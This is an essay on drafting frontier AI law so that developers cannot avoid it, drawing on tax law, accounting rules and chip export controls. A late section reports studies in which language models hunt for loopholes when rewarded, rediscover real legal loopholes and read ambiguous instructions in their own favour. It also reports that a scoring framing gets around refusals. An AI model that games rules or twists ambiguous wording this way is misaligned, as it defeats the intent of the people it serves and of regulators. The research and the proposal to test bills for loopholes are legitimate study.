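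Trade secrets are a good reason to limit what the public sees of an audit report, but they hardly justify withholding it from the state. Illinois already exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from its public records law, so it could give the Attorney General the full report without publishing any of it.

The shortage of qualified auditors is harder to solve. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that AB 1405 was "premature" because no objective standards existed for judging auditors, and that a register without such standards would produce audits of questionable quality (Citizen Portal). Her concern is reasonable. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) found that even New York's much narrower law left auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Three firms produced more than half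 of the published audits under that law, according to AI Audits USA. Auditors of frontier AI will have fewer clients, so losing one could be serious. California's register may open a year after Illinois' first audits are due to begin.

If states wait for a mature auditing profession, they might wait indefinitely, since few people will train for work that no law requires. In the meantime, states could ask auditors to do a smaller job properly, by rerunning a few of a developer's tests instead of judging its whole safety programme. Suppose Birch reports 50 tests and ran ten of them so weakly that the scores mean little. An auditor who picked five of the 50 at random and repeated them with more attempts would have about a 69% chance of picking at least one of the ten. Birch wouldn't know in advance which five the auditor would pick, so its safest course would be to run all 50 properly.

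## Precise rules, broad standards and anti-avoidance clauses

An auditor who repeats Birch's hacking tests needs to know how Birch should have run them. Legislators could write a rule, which fixes in advance what a developer must do. If the rule required ten attempts at each attack, Birch could obey it while allowing its model only a minute per attempt. Legislators could instead write a standard, which leaves a regulator or court to judge afterwards whether the developer did enough. If the standard told Birch to test its model "thoroughly enough to reveal its real abilities", Birch could argue that one attempt was thorough.

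### What rules and standards cost

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice between a rule and a standard as a question of when to work out what the law requires. A rule usually takes legislators more effort to write, because they have to settle the details first. A standard takes little effort to write, but everyone who has to follow it must work out what it requires of them, and courts must do the same when they apply it to past conduct.

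A rule therefore suits decisions that come up often. In an invented example, a rule costs $2 million to write, mostly for expert advice and hearings, and $10,000 each time a developer applies it. A standard costs $200,000 to write and $100,000 each time, because every application needs a legal opinion. The rule costs $1.8 million more at the start but saves $90,000 per use, so it pays for itself after 20 uses. If ten developers each update a model every month, reaching 20 uses takes two months. If the law deals with a rare kind of accident that happens three times a year, reaching 20 uses takes almost seven years, and the rule would probably be out of date by then.

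Kaplow also expects people to follow rules more closely than standards, because they can more easily find out what a rule requires. This is true of Alder, but Birch uses the same information to find out what the rule doesn't cover.

Some of the gaps that Birch finds exist because the rule is short. Kaplow treats a rule's level of detail as a separate question from when lawmakers fill in the details. "Ten attempts" doesn't specify the time allowed, the tools or the version of the model. A longer rule could specify all three and fit its purpose better, but legislators would have to work out each detail, and Birch could look for a way around each one.

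### Creative compliance

The sociologist of law Doreen McBarnet calls Birch's approach "creative compliance", keeping to the letter of a law while undermining the policy behind it. In *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, McBarnet (2001) draws on interviews with lawyers, accountants and officials in Britain and Australia, and argues that precise definitions and thresholds suit creative compliance particularly well.

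British employers, for example, had to pay national insurance contributions on salaries but not on shares, so some financial firms paid large bonuses in shares that staff could sell at once. The government extended the charge to any commodity traded on a recognised exchange. Firms then paid bonuses in fine wine, which was easy to sell but not traded on an exchange.

A broader definition can also fail. In the 1980s, British companies had to include their subsidiaries' debts in their accounts. A subsidiary was a company in which the parent owned more than half the equity or controlled who sat on the board. A parent could own exactly half, let its bank own the rest, and appoint half the directors, but give its own directors two votes each. The parent then ran the company without having to report its debts. Parliament responded in 1989 with a catch-all definition based on whether the parent actually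 exercised control, and deliberately didn't define control any further. Companies then set up 50–50 joint ventures and claimed that neither partner exercised control, which kept the debts out of both partners' accounts.

Broad principles also tend to turn back into rules. A British accounting standard of the 1990s told companies to report the substance of their transactions, not just their legal form. It took nine years and four drafts, during which companies demanded guidance on how it would apply. The drafters supplied detailed examples, which some companies treated as new rules to get around. McBarnet describes principles also turning into rules through lobbying, officials' rulings on individual cases, and even silence, because companies may take a failure to challenge a scheme as approval.

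Judges add to the problem when they explain their decisions. In *Ramsay*, a British tax case, the judges disregarded an artificial loss created by a circular series of transactions, remarking that the deals had no business purpose and were "all over by lunch". Designers of later schemes built in a business purpose, recorded it in the minutes and spread the steps over a longer period.

The European Commission has already turned one principle of AI law into a number, with its one-third presumption for companies that modify someone else's model. Honest companies needed a number like this, but a less cooperative company can also use it to work out how far it can go without triggering the presumption.

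McBarnet's cases show how companies get around principles but not how often, because schemes that firms abandon for fear of a broad principle leave little trace. She accepts that uncertainty can make companies cautious. The chairman of Britain's accounting standards board made a similar point when he compared his regime to a cross-eyed javelin thrower, who may not win but keeps the crowd on the edge of its seats.

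### A simulation of firms near the line

*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) used a computer simulation to test whether precise rules draw firms towards the legal limit. Each run had 80 simulated firms and lasted 240 periods. In each period, every firm chose one of seven strategies, ranging from doing more than the law required to openly breaking it. Firms learned from experience which strategies were profitable and sometimes copied successful rivals. The regulator set a maximum level of risk, initially 0.58, and a firm counted as "just inside the line" if its risk was at most 0.045 below the limit.

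The simulation compared five kinds of regulation, with 30 runs of each. The results below are averages over the last 30% of each run, after the firms had had time to learn. A "precise" rule here is one that software can check, which the study calls "computable".

| Design | Share of firms just inside the line | Harm to consumers (index) |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous rules that never change | 0.367 | 0.175 |
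| Precise rules that never change | 0.411 | 0.202 |
| Precise rules with anti-gaming measures | 0.380 | 0.177 |

Precise rules put more firms just inside the limit and increased harm. Under the anti-gaming design, the regulator varied its audits at random, adjusted the rules over time, and used an outcome check, stepping in when it saw signs of actual harm even if a firm was within the limit. Adjusting the rules did little on its own to move firms away from the limit. Compared run by run with unchanging precise rules, the full design cut the share of firms near the limit by 0.032 and harm by 0.025, without raising the expected number of audits. Most of the fall in harm came from the outcome check. Removing that check in a smaller set of 12 runs raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the random variation raised it only to 0.179.

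All of these data are synthetic, so they show only that precise rules could draw firms towards the line under the study's assumptions, not how often real firms behave this way. Some of the assumptions also favour the result. The precise rules differed from the ambiguous ones in several respects at once, including how fast firms adjusted and how readily they copied each other. When only the regulator's measurements became more precise, the share near the line was 0.376, compared with 0.413 for the full set of changes in the same 12-run test. The benefit of the anti-gaming design disappeared when the band that counted as near the line was 0.080 instead of 0.045.

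In the table, ambiguous rules did slightly better than precise rules with anti-gaming measures, but the comparison leaves out much of the case for precision. The simulation has no courts and no differences in legal advice, which is where ambiguity would hurt Alder most and give Birch the most room to argue.

### "Reasonable" measures and industry practice

Reasonable care is the most familiar standard in American law. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A duty like this can cover a distilled model, a weak test or a trick that nobody has thought of yet, and a developer can't satisfy it just by meeting a numerical threshold.

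Whether a safeguard is reasonable depends partly on the expense and delay it would cause, which the developer knows better than anyone else. If Birch claims that outside testing would delay a release by three months, the Attorney General may have no evidence that three weeks would be enough. Courts often look at what other companies do when they lack such evidence, but frontier AI has only a few companies, and they may all be omitting the same safeguard.

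American courts can find common practice inadequate. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that their crews would have avoided if they had heard the forecast. Few tugs carried working radios at the time, but the court still held the owners responsible. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Under that approach, Birch couldn't defend a weak test just by showing that its rivals also ran weak tests.

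But a court would have to find that better tests were available and worth their cost. If Alder has stopped testing because Birch did, the court has lost the best evidence that careful testing is practical. The EU's AI Act partly addresses this by requiring model evaluations to reflect the "state of the art", so they are compared with the best available methods rather than the usual ones. Legislators could write the same standard into a duty of reasonable care. They could also name practices that a court must consider, such as outside testing, so that a developer that skipped them would have to explain why.

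### Clauses aimed at avoidance

Lawmakers can keep a rule and add a standard that applies only to attempts to get around it. Tax law has used this approach the longest.

In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), Evelyn Gregory wanted to sell shares that belonged to a company she owned. If the company had given them to her directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead, she created a second company, had the first transfer the shares to it, and dissolved the new company within days so that the shares passed to her. She claimed the lower tax that applied to a corporate reorganisation, and every step followed the statute's wording. The US Supreme Court accepted that taxpayers may reduce their taxes by lawful means, but held that her transaction was not the kind of reorganisation the statute intended, because the second company had no business to conduct. Lawyers call this approach substance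 over form.

Many countries have since written the idea into statute as a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets tax authorities disregard arrangements made to obtain a tax advantage that the law didn't intend. These rules differ mainly in how bad an arrangement has to be before they apply. In the United States, Congress codified part of the judges' doctrine in 2010. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction must change the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving federal income tax. Britain's 2013 rule is narrower. It covers arrangements that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action", so it doesn't apply if reasonable people could disagree about whether the arrangement was reasonable.

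The evidence on how well such powers work is mixed. According to McBarnet, Australia's tax authorities had seen judges weaken a general anti-avoidance rule. British tax inspectors needed permission from head office to rely on *Ramsay*, because losing a poorly chosen case could have damaged the doctrine everywhere. The panel that enforced British accounting rules could override technical compliance to ensure that accounts gave "a true and fair view". In its first ten years, the panel never used the power for that purpose, although McBarnet found that questionable schemes continued. These cases show that officials may be reluctant to use a broad power. Even so, the power's existence may have led some companies to behave better.

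The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, has a clause closer to what an AI law would need. Article 13 forbids companies from splitting up their services to stay below the thresholds for coverage. It also forbids a covered company from undermining effective compliance with its main obligations, whether through contracts, technical means or interface design. The Commission doesn't have to prove intent under the second prohibition, so it can act against a platform that must let users switch to a rival's service but hides the button under six menus.

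SB 53 has no similar article. A version for AI could disregard any division of training, ownership or releases that a developer made to escape a duty. It would help against the training run split between two companies and the sale to a buyer that has trained nothing, but only if the companies chose those arrangements to escape the duty.

### How judges read the wording

A court may reach much the same result without an anti-avoidance clause if it interprets a law according to its purpose. The EU's Court of Justice routinely considers a provision's context and aims as well as its wording. It also has a doctrine against abuse of EU law. In *Emsland-Stärke* (2000), a German company had collected export subsidies for starch products that went to Switzerland and came straight back. The Court held that a company can lose such a benefit if its formal compliance did not achieve the rules' purpose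 and it artificially created the conditions for the benefit in order to obtain it.

Even this doctrine has limits that would help Birch. The Court reasoned that a penalty would have needed a clear and unambiguous legal basis, but that repaying the subsidy was not a penalty. A purposive reading of the AI Act might therefore justify requiring a developer to assess a model more readily than it would justify fining the developer for not having done so earlier.

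Textualism, the approach that now dominates the US Supreme Court, gives more weight to the ordinary meaning of a statute's words than other approaches do. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Court considered bump stocks, devices that let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. Federal law defines a machine gun as one that fires more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger". The majority held that a rifle with a bump stock doesn't meet the definition, because the trigger still resets between shots. Justice Samuel Alito agreed and added that Congress could amend the law.

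Textualists argue that legislators vote on words. A purpose that a judge infers later may be one that half of them would have rejected, and a developer that follows the published text shouldn't have to guess at it. SB 53, for example, was meant both to produce disclosure and to spare smaller companies, and a judge can't tell from those aims alone which should prevail in a close case.

State courts don't have to read state laws the way the US Supreme Court reads federal ones. California's courts start with the words but aim to find what the Legislature intended, and SB 53 requires them to construe it liberally. Birch's literal reading is therefore less likely to succeed there than the contrast with Europe suggests. It would probably have a better chance if Congress passed the same text as a federal law.

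### One duty, drafted three ways

Alder and Birch are still updating their products every month, gaining three percentage points on a hacking test each time and 36 over a year. Legislators now want to end the discretion that let Birch release every update without a new report. Their first draft is a precise rule:

> A large frontier developer shall publish a new risk assessment before releasing a version of a frontier model that scores at least ten percentage points higher on the state's hacking test than the last version it assessed.

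Alder reports on its fourth, eighth and twelfth updates. Birch adds nine points to its model in three updates, then puts the next nine improvements into a separate program that breaks a hacking task into steps and feeds them to the model. Customers who use the program with the model get the full 36 points. Birch publishes nothing, because the model itself has gained only nine.

Legislators could add "and any software supplied with it" to the rule, and Birch could then let a partner supply the software. They try a standard instead:

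> A large frontier developer shall publish a new risk assessment before releasing changes that, together with all others since its last assessment, materially increase catastrophic risk.

The separate program no longer helps Birch, because the duty covers all changes. But nobody knows how many points count as a material increase. Suppose lawyers think a court might set the threshold anywhere between four and 16 points. Alder is cautious and reports whenever it has gained at least four, which happens every second update, so it publishes six reports a year. Birch waits until it has gained at least 16, which takes six updates, so it publishes two. If Birch were bolder, it would publish none and argue that criminals could already get similar help elsewhere. The Attorney General would then have to prove how a gain of 36 points affects the chance of a catastrophe, and experts could disagree about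 that for years.

The third draft keeps the precise rule and adds a clause:

> Changes to a model and to software used with it count as changes to one version if the developer separated or arranged them to avoid or delay an assessment. A developer that benefits from such a separation must show that it would have separated the changes anyway.

Alder goes back to three reports a year. If it also sells a separate coding tool, it has to keep a record of why the tool is separate, which takes little work. Birch will have learned from the tax schemes and will have minutes showing that separate software is easier to update. The Attorney General can point out that Birch first identified this advantage when its model was one point below the threshold. The two sides are now arguing about Birch's reasons, for which there is evidence in emails, dates and witness testimony, and Birch has the burden of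 proof.

| Draft | Alder's reports in a year | Birch's reports in a year | What they would argue about in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise rule | 3 | 0 | Very little; Birch has complied |
| Standard | 6 | 2, or none if it is bold | How much risk is material |
| Rule with an anti-avoidance clause | 3 | 3 if it expects to lose; otherwise 0 | Why Birch separated the software |

The third draft is the best of these, but it still relies on motive. If Birch had always sold its software separately, it could move every improvement into that software and have a good chance of winning. Legislators could drop the reference to motive and count the model together with any software that customers normally use with it. That would be harder to avoid, but it would also make developers responsible for testing other companies' products. Better wording also can't make up for a low penalty. If the maximum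 is $1 million, a developer that saves $20 million by not reporting might ignore all three drafts.

### Fair notice, discretion and excessive caution

Developers can object that a broad standard or anti-avoidance clause punishes them for conduct that nobody told them was illegal. American courts can strike down a law that is too vague to give fair notice, but they are less strict about rules for businesses. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said that businesses can be expected to consult the law before acting and may be able to ask officials what it means. It added that a law may be less vague if it applies only to people who knew what they were doing. That favours a clause limited to deliberate avoidance, since a developer that splits its product to escape a duty would struggle to claim it didn't know about the duty.

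Broad wording also gives officials more discretion, so an Attorney General could use it against an unpopular company and leave a friendly one alone. McBarnet's evidence suggests that officials are at least as likely to be too cautious, but an official who rarely uses a power can still use it unfairly. Britain requires its tax authority to ask an independent panel for an opinion before applying its general anti-avoidance rule, and the panel publishes anonymised versions of its opinions. The study by He also recommends notice, written reasons, records and review. An AI law could adopt all of these safeguards for decisions under an anti-avoidance clause without delaying ordinary cases much.

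The objection to standards that matters most for uneven compliance is that they can widen the gap in costs between Alder and Birch that the law was meant to close. Principles are supposed to let firms comply in new ways, but firms that don't know what enforcers will accept may behave conservatively, as Alder's six reports illustrate. Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, describes this as a paradox of the British approach to financial regulation. A bold firm, meanwhile, can treat the same uncertainty as room to litigate.

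Black recommends combining principles with detailed rules, because principles need more detail in some areas and rules alone leave gaps that some firms exploit. The combination also needs an active regulator. Ford's *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis* argues that the crisis showed the risks of principles without one, but that a rush to detailed rules would be the wrong response. California is poorly placed to use this combination because no state office routinely examines how developers apply SB 53.

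A safe harbour can give careful developers some certainty under a standard by listing steps that count as compliance, though other steps may count too. Under the second draft, for example, legislators could provide that a developer complies if it assesses its model and the software sold with it every four months. Alder would go from six reports a year to three and would no longer have to worry about how a court might apply the standard.

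Birch could also use the safe harbour by releasing a much more dangerous version the day after an assessment and waiting four months to report on it. The study of simulated firms suggests a way to limit this. Evidence of harm would lead to a review or the loss of the safe harbour, not automatically to a penalty. Legislators could apply the same approach to a sudden jump in a test score of, say, 20 points. Birch would then have to justify its conduct under the general standard, as it would without the safe harbour.

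Advance rulings deal with cases that no list anticipates. A developer describes what it plans to do, and the regulator says whether the duty applies. Before Alder pays for another assessment, it could ask whether its separate coding tool counts. SB 53 has no procedure for this, but New York's new office could be a natural place for one.

Rulings can also help people look for gaps. McBarnet found that British advisers often asked tax officials about "hypothetical" or "no-names" transactions. The officials disliked giving such advice, although they learned from the questions which schemes were in circulation. An AI regulator could answer only named developers with real plans, make each ruling depend on full disclosure, and let it expire after a year. Publishing a short version of each ruling, without trade secrets, would give Alder's competitors the same guidance.

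Birch may prefer not to ask, because it might get an answer it doesn't like. US tax law gives companies a reason to disclose doubtful arrangements. When a transaction fails the economic substance test, the penalty is 20% of the unpaid tax if the taxpayer disclosed the relevant facts in its return, and 40% if it didn't. A frontier AI law could likewise double the penalty for a developer that relied on a doubtful reading without telling the regulator.

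## Amending the law as developers adapt

Once officials know how Birch has got around a duty, lawmakers can change the wording. Birch then reads the new wording and looks for another gap. How much Birch gains from this cycle depends on two delays. Let u be the time Birch needs to find and use a new gap after each amendment, and m the time lawmakers then need to notice and close it. The share of the time that Birch spends using a gap is

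m / (u + m)

If Birch needs one month to get around an amendment and lawmakers need 12 to close the new gap, Birch is using a gap 92% of the time. If lawmakers worked twice as fast, that would only fall to 86%. If each amendment took Birch 12 months to get around, it would fall to 50%, even if lawmakers were no faster.

Birch's delay depends on what it has to change. It can rewrite a policy in an afternoon, but developing a new way of training models may take months. The lawmakers' delay includes the time it takes to notice the problem, agree that it matters, draft an amendment, and wait for the new text to take effect. US export controls on AI chips show how long these steps can take.

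### Chips designed to fit the rules

The US Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), released its first broad limits on sales of AI chips to China on 7 October 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A chip needed a licence if it exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.

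Nvidia's A100 chip met both conditions. About a month later, Nvidia announced the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 it made the H800, a similar version of its newer H100. Lowering the data rate was enough to avoid the rule because it covered only chips that met both conditions, just as SB 1047 covered only models that met both its compute and cost thresholds. The rule still had some effect, since slower links between chips make it harder to train one model on thousands of them.

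BIS announced a revision on 17 October 2023. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the revision replaced link speed with "performance density", which is roughly the processing score divided by the chip's area. A data-centre chip that scored 4,800 or more now needed a licence however slow its links were. The density test stopped manufacturers from splitting a powerful chip into several small ones. Sellers of some chips below these limits, in a "gray zone", had to notify BIS before exporting them. The revision also extended licensing to 43 countries, to stop buyers from routing chips through them.

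The 2022 limits were due to remain in force until mid-November (National Law Review, 2023), which would have given Chinese buyers a month to stock up. On 23 October the government told Nvidia to apply the new limits to its chips at once, closing a gap that had been open for just over a year.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a processing score of about 2,370, just below the 2,400 at which the gray zone started for a chip of its density. In April 2025, about 17 months after the revision took effect, the US government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence too.

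The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later loosened its policy. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for certain China licences that BIS had previously presumed it would refuse. The change covers Nvidia's H200, which scores about 16,000 on BIS's performance measure. The text in the Federal Register sets conditions, including that shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of those to customers in the United States. This was a change of policy and not a loophole, but it left BIS willing to consider exports of a chip almost seven times as powerful, by its own measure, as one it had restricted nine months earlier.

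Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries, because the controls covered shipments of hardware but not remote use. BIS did not restrict this until 19 November 2026, more than four years after the first limits. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that gives a company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China more than 12 million points of processing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that threshold at about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

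A company could still do a lot of computing without reaching the new threshold. If 750 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second and average 40% of that rate, they would complete about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a year of training, just under the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A company could also rent 700 chips from each of five operators. BIS adds together "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads, so the company couldn't easily use all 3,500 chips for one training run, but it could use them for five separate jobs.

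### Subsidiaries and the ownership rule

BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy, and exporters need a licence to supply them. Until 2025, the restrictions on a listed company did not cover its legally separate foreign subsidiaries unless BIS listed them too. A listed company could therefore set up a new subsidiary and buy through it until BIS noticed. According to the Federal Register (2025), BIS issued one rule after another to add such companies.

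The Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, closed this gap by covering any foreign company that is at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by listed entities. Stakes are added together, so a company owned 30% by one listed firm and 20% by another is covered. The Entity List dates from February 1997, so the gap had been open for more than 28 years. Difficulty in drafting does not explain the delay, because BIS copied the 50% test from a rule the Treasury had long applied to sanctions.

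The rule had been in force for six weeks when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) suspended it for a year. On 9 November 2026, the day the suspension was due to end, BIS extended it through 10 January 2027 (Dechert, *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal*, 2026). The United States agreed to the suspension in return for China suspending restrictions on rare earth mineral exports (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027*, 2026), so it had little to do with how well the rule worked.

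If the rule returns unchanged, it will have another gap. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) points out that the rule depends on ownership, not control, so a listed company could own 49% of a business, appoint most of its board, and stay outside the automatic restrictions. BIS treats a large minority stake as a warning sign that exporters must investigate. SB 53 instead relies on control, but doesn't define it. A drafter could cover both cases by counting an owner that has either half the shares or actual control.

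| Change | Gap it addressed | How long the gap had been open | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip revision, October 2023 | Powerful chips with slower links, such as the A800 and H800 | Just over a year | Chips just under the new limits, such as the H20 |
| Letter to Nvidia, April 2025 | The H20 | About 17 months | Renting chips abroad |
| Affiliates Rule, September 2025 | Unlisted foreign subsidiaries | More than 28 years | Everything as before, during the suspension; 49% stakes if the rule returns |
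| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Renting chips abroad | Just over four years | Renting up to about 750 chips |

These delays occurred even though BIS can change its rules unusually quickly. Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) explains that a 2018 law exempts BIS from the usual duties to invite comments on a rule and to wait before putting it into effect. Most of the time must therefore have gone on noticing the problem, deciding what to do about it, and weighing a fix against trade and diplomatic concerns. A state that gave its AI regulator equally quick procedures might still take a year to close a gap.

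Chips are also easier to monitor than AI models. Nvidia announced its new products and published their specifications, so BIS could see what it had to respond to, whereas Birch can keep its training compute private.

### Models that search for loopholes

AI may shorten the developer's side of the cycle. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether a language model would find loopholes if its only goal was a high score. They built 72 simulated settings, each with a set of rules, a role for the model to play, and a scoring system. Thirty-two came from real rules, on subjects such as insider trading, bankruptcy and drug patents, that institutions had later amended to close known loopholes. The researchers removed the amendments and kept them as an answer key. The other 40 were 20 invented settings with planted loopholes and a fantasy or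 science fiction version of each.

In each setting, Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, read the rules and scoring system and wrote a plan. A second model, Gemini-3-flash, translated the plan into actions, worked out the consequences from instructions that Qwen couldn't see, and awarded points. Qwen had six attempts per round for ten rounds, and after each round reinforcement learning adjusted it towards the plans that scored best. Whenever a plan successfully exploited a loophole, the system wrote a patch and added it to the rules. Any later plan that violated a patch earned no points.

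In a setting about airline tickets, the model earned points for reaching its destination cheaply, and nobody told it to look for loopholes. It proposed buying a ticket to a city beyond its real destination when that was cheaper, and getting off at the connection. It would carry only hand luggage, since checked bags go to the final city, and would keep its frequent-flyer account off the booking. The plan matched nine of the ten countermeasures in the answer key.

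Across the 32 historical settings, the trained model rediscovered the loopholes behind 61.25% of the real amendments, and 90.85% of the strategies it found matched an amendment in the answer key. Liu and colleagues also took 60 plans from the same model without the training. Those plans covered 53.75% of the amendments, and 84.34% of their strategies matched. A company could therefore get most of the benefit by asking an ordinary model for plans 60 times.

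In five of the settings, Liu and colleagues continued for 100 rounds, and despite the patches, the model kept finding loopholes, including 65 for the airline and 64 for drug patents. Many patches blocked the wording of a plan but not the mechanism behind it, so the model found a more compliant-looking way to do the same thing. But the patches did make loopholes less profitable, so the results are more encouraging for regulators than they look from the growing number of loopholes. Scores peaked early and then fell in four of the five settings, and by the last round, none of the model's attempts passed the checks in four of the five.

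All the outcomes behind these figures were simulated, so no real airline or court could object to the strategies. Gemini also decided whether a strategy matched an amendment. It agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sampled pairs, but two humans working independently agreed on only 83, so such matching is uncertain.

The model may also have memorized the real cases. Travel forums discuss cheap-ticket tricks, and lawyers have written about drug-patent loopholes for decades. In the drug-patent setting, the model's patches followed the order of the real reforms of 2003 and 2013 and then matched proposals that Congress has not enacted. Liu and colleagues treat this as a sign of how far the search can go, but those proposals are public too, so the model may have memorized them as well. The fictional settings are a partial check, because nobody had written about their rules before. The trained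 model found 52.10% of the planted loopholes in those settings, so memorization can't explain everything. But the untrained model found 60.60%, which makes it doubtful that the training taught a general skill.

In an earlier experiment, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) studied ambiguity, which matters more for a phrase like "substantially modified". In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, they told models to keep as many objects as possible but to comply with a user, who then asked for "some" of them. In 318 of 480 trials, Llama-3.1-70B handed over exactly one object. When asked separately, it always recognised that the user wanted more than one.

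In another test, a model acting as a tax agent had to apply a law in the form "A and B or C", which has two meanings depending on where the brackets go. The researchers then swapped the tax rates so that the other meaning gave the lower tax. Some models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tended to choose whichever meaning saved tax. Others did not, and all of these models are now old. A developer's lawyer has always been able to read an ambiguous clause in the developer's favor, but a model can do this for every clause in a statute in minutes.

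For the largest developers, speed matters more than the saving in legal fees, which is trivial. If lawmakers need 12 months to close a gap, and a model finds one in a month when Birch's lawyers would have needed 12, the share of time Birch spends using a gap rises from 50% to 92%. Model refusals are unlikely to prevent this. Liu and colleagues found that models often refused a blunt request to find a loophole, but almost never refused when the task was to get a high score.

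### Testing a bill before it passes

Legislators can use the same method first. Liu and colleagues suggest using a model to search proposed rules for loopholes before the rules take effect, since their model found more than half of the loopholes that institutions had closed only after the fact.

Legislators could have spent an afternoon testing the ten-point reporting rule before Birch had a lawful product to defend. They could have given an AI model Birch's role and awarded it points for each month of improvements without an assessment. The model might have found the loophole Birch used, which was to put its improvements into separate software. If it had then found a way around their first patch, they would have known that the patch fixed the rule's wording but left the underlying loophole open.

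However, Liu and colleagues could measure precision only because they knew which loopholes institutions had closed, and no such record exists for a new bill. They describe the output as "adversarial hypothesis generation rather than legal advice". Lawyers and engineers would have to discard plans that a court would reject or that no developer could carry out. Legislators might also want to leave some gaps open, such as an exemption for universities.

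Birch can also run its own test. Suppose a bill has ten gaps, and the state's test and Birch's test each independently find 60% of them. Without the state's test, Birch would find six. If the state closed the six it found, Birch could expect to find 2.4 of the remaining four. Birch would find fewer if both used similar models that found the same gaps, and more if it had a better model that it hadn't released. Developers will often have such a model, so the state might reasonably ask for access to it to run its own test.

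Opponents could use a published list of gaps to argue that the bill was hopeless, and Birch could exploit any that remained in the law. Legislators could fix the worst gaps first, then publish the results with the final text. A bill test is cheap enough that it seems worth doing despite these difficulties, but it can't replace later amendments, because nobody can test a law against techniques that don't exist yet.

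### Who can change the law quickly

Suppose Birch starts using a new gap on 1 February 2027 by training a model just below a compute threshold with a method that makes it as capable as larger models.

The AI Act authorises the European Commission to amend the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, and to add benchmarks and indicators, by adopting a "delegated act". The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. If drafting takes a few months, the Commission could close the gap by the end of 2027. It could also designate Birch's model individually in the meantime.

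California's process is slower. The Department of Technology makes its recommendations once a year, so it would probably first mention the new method in January 2028. A bill passed that year would normally take effect in January 2029, 23 months after Birch began. A senator who acted in February 2027 without waiting for the department could cut that to 11 months. An urgency bill takes effect as soon as the governor signs it, but it needs a two-thirds vote in both houses.

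New York's new office can make rules without a vote in the legislature. State law normally requires it to publish a proposal and allow 60 days for comments, though it can issue temporary rules in an emergency. But its rules can't contradict the statute. The office could probably clarify what "substantially modified" means or which operations count as training, but not change the 10^26 threshold. Birch's model would stay outside New York's law until legislators acted, unless Birch had miscounted its training operations.

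| Means | What it can change | When it could close Birch's gap | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | The compute threshold; benchmarks and indicators | Late 2027 | Parliament or the Council |
| California's yearly review | Nothing directly; it recommends new definitions | January 2028 to January 2029 | The Legislature or the governor |
| New York rules | Details that the statute leaves open | Not this gap; others within months | The courts or the legislature |
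| Expiry date | Whatever part of the law expires | On the chosen date | The legislature, by renewing the old text |

An expiry date forces legislators to return to a law, but its effect depends on which part expires. If SB 53 itself lapsed in 2030, Birch could get rid of a law it disliked just by delaying the renewal. If only the law's revenue exemption lapsed, the companies that benefit from the exemption would have to persuade legislators to keep it. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule works the second way, because the rule returns automatically unless BIS acts. BIS acted on the last day, so even a well-chosen default only guarantees that someone has to make a decision.

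### Speed, stability and capture

Frequent changes are hard on careful developers. Alder might plan a four-month training run around a threshold that changes halfway through. Lawmakers could apply a new threshold only to runs that begin after they announce it. Birch would then have a reason to start a run early, as chip buyers had a reason to stock up in October 2023, so lawmakers should keep the notice period short.

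AI could make amendments less expensive to comply with. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect future systems to run safety tests, watch for incidents, write transparency reports and turn new legal requirements into internal procedures. A developer could then respond to an amendment partly by updating its software. Some costs would remain, because software can't guard a building or shorten a waiting period set by law.

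O'Keefe and Frazier also propose "automatability triggers", which would delay a regulation until software can do most of the work of complying with it. In their example, a law on exporting dangerous models would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that a suitable testing tool existed. The tool could wrongly flag or clear no more than 1% of models and cost no more than $10,000 per evaluation. This would protect small companies better than a revenue threshold does, because it limits what compliance costs rather than who must comply.

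They acknowledge that the danger might arrive before the tool does. A trigger also gives the least cooperative developer a reason to dispute every tool's error rate, since its duties don't begin until the dispute ends. Once officials had approved a tool, Birch could privately test its model with it and adjust the model until it passed. Triggers therefore suit expensive, non-urgent paperwork better than they suit duties to prevent a catastrophe.

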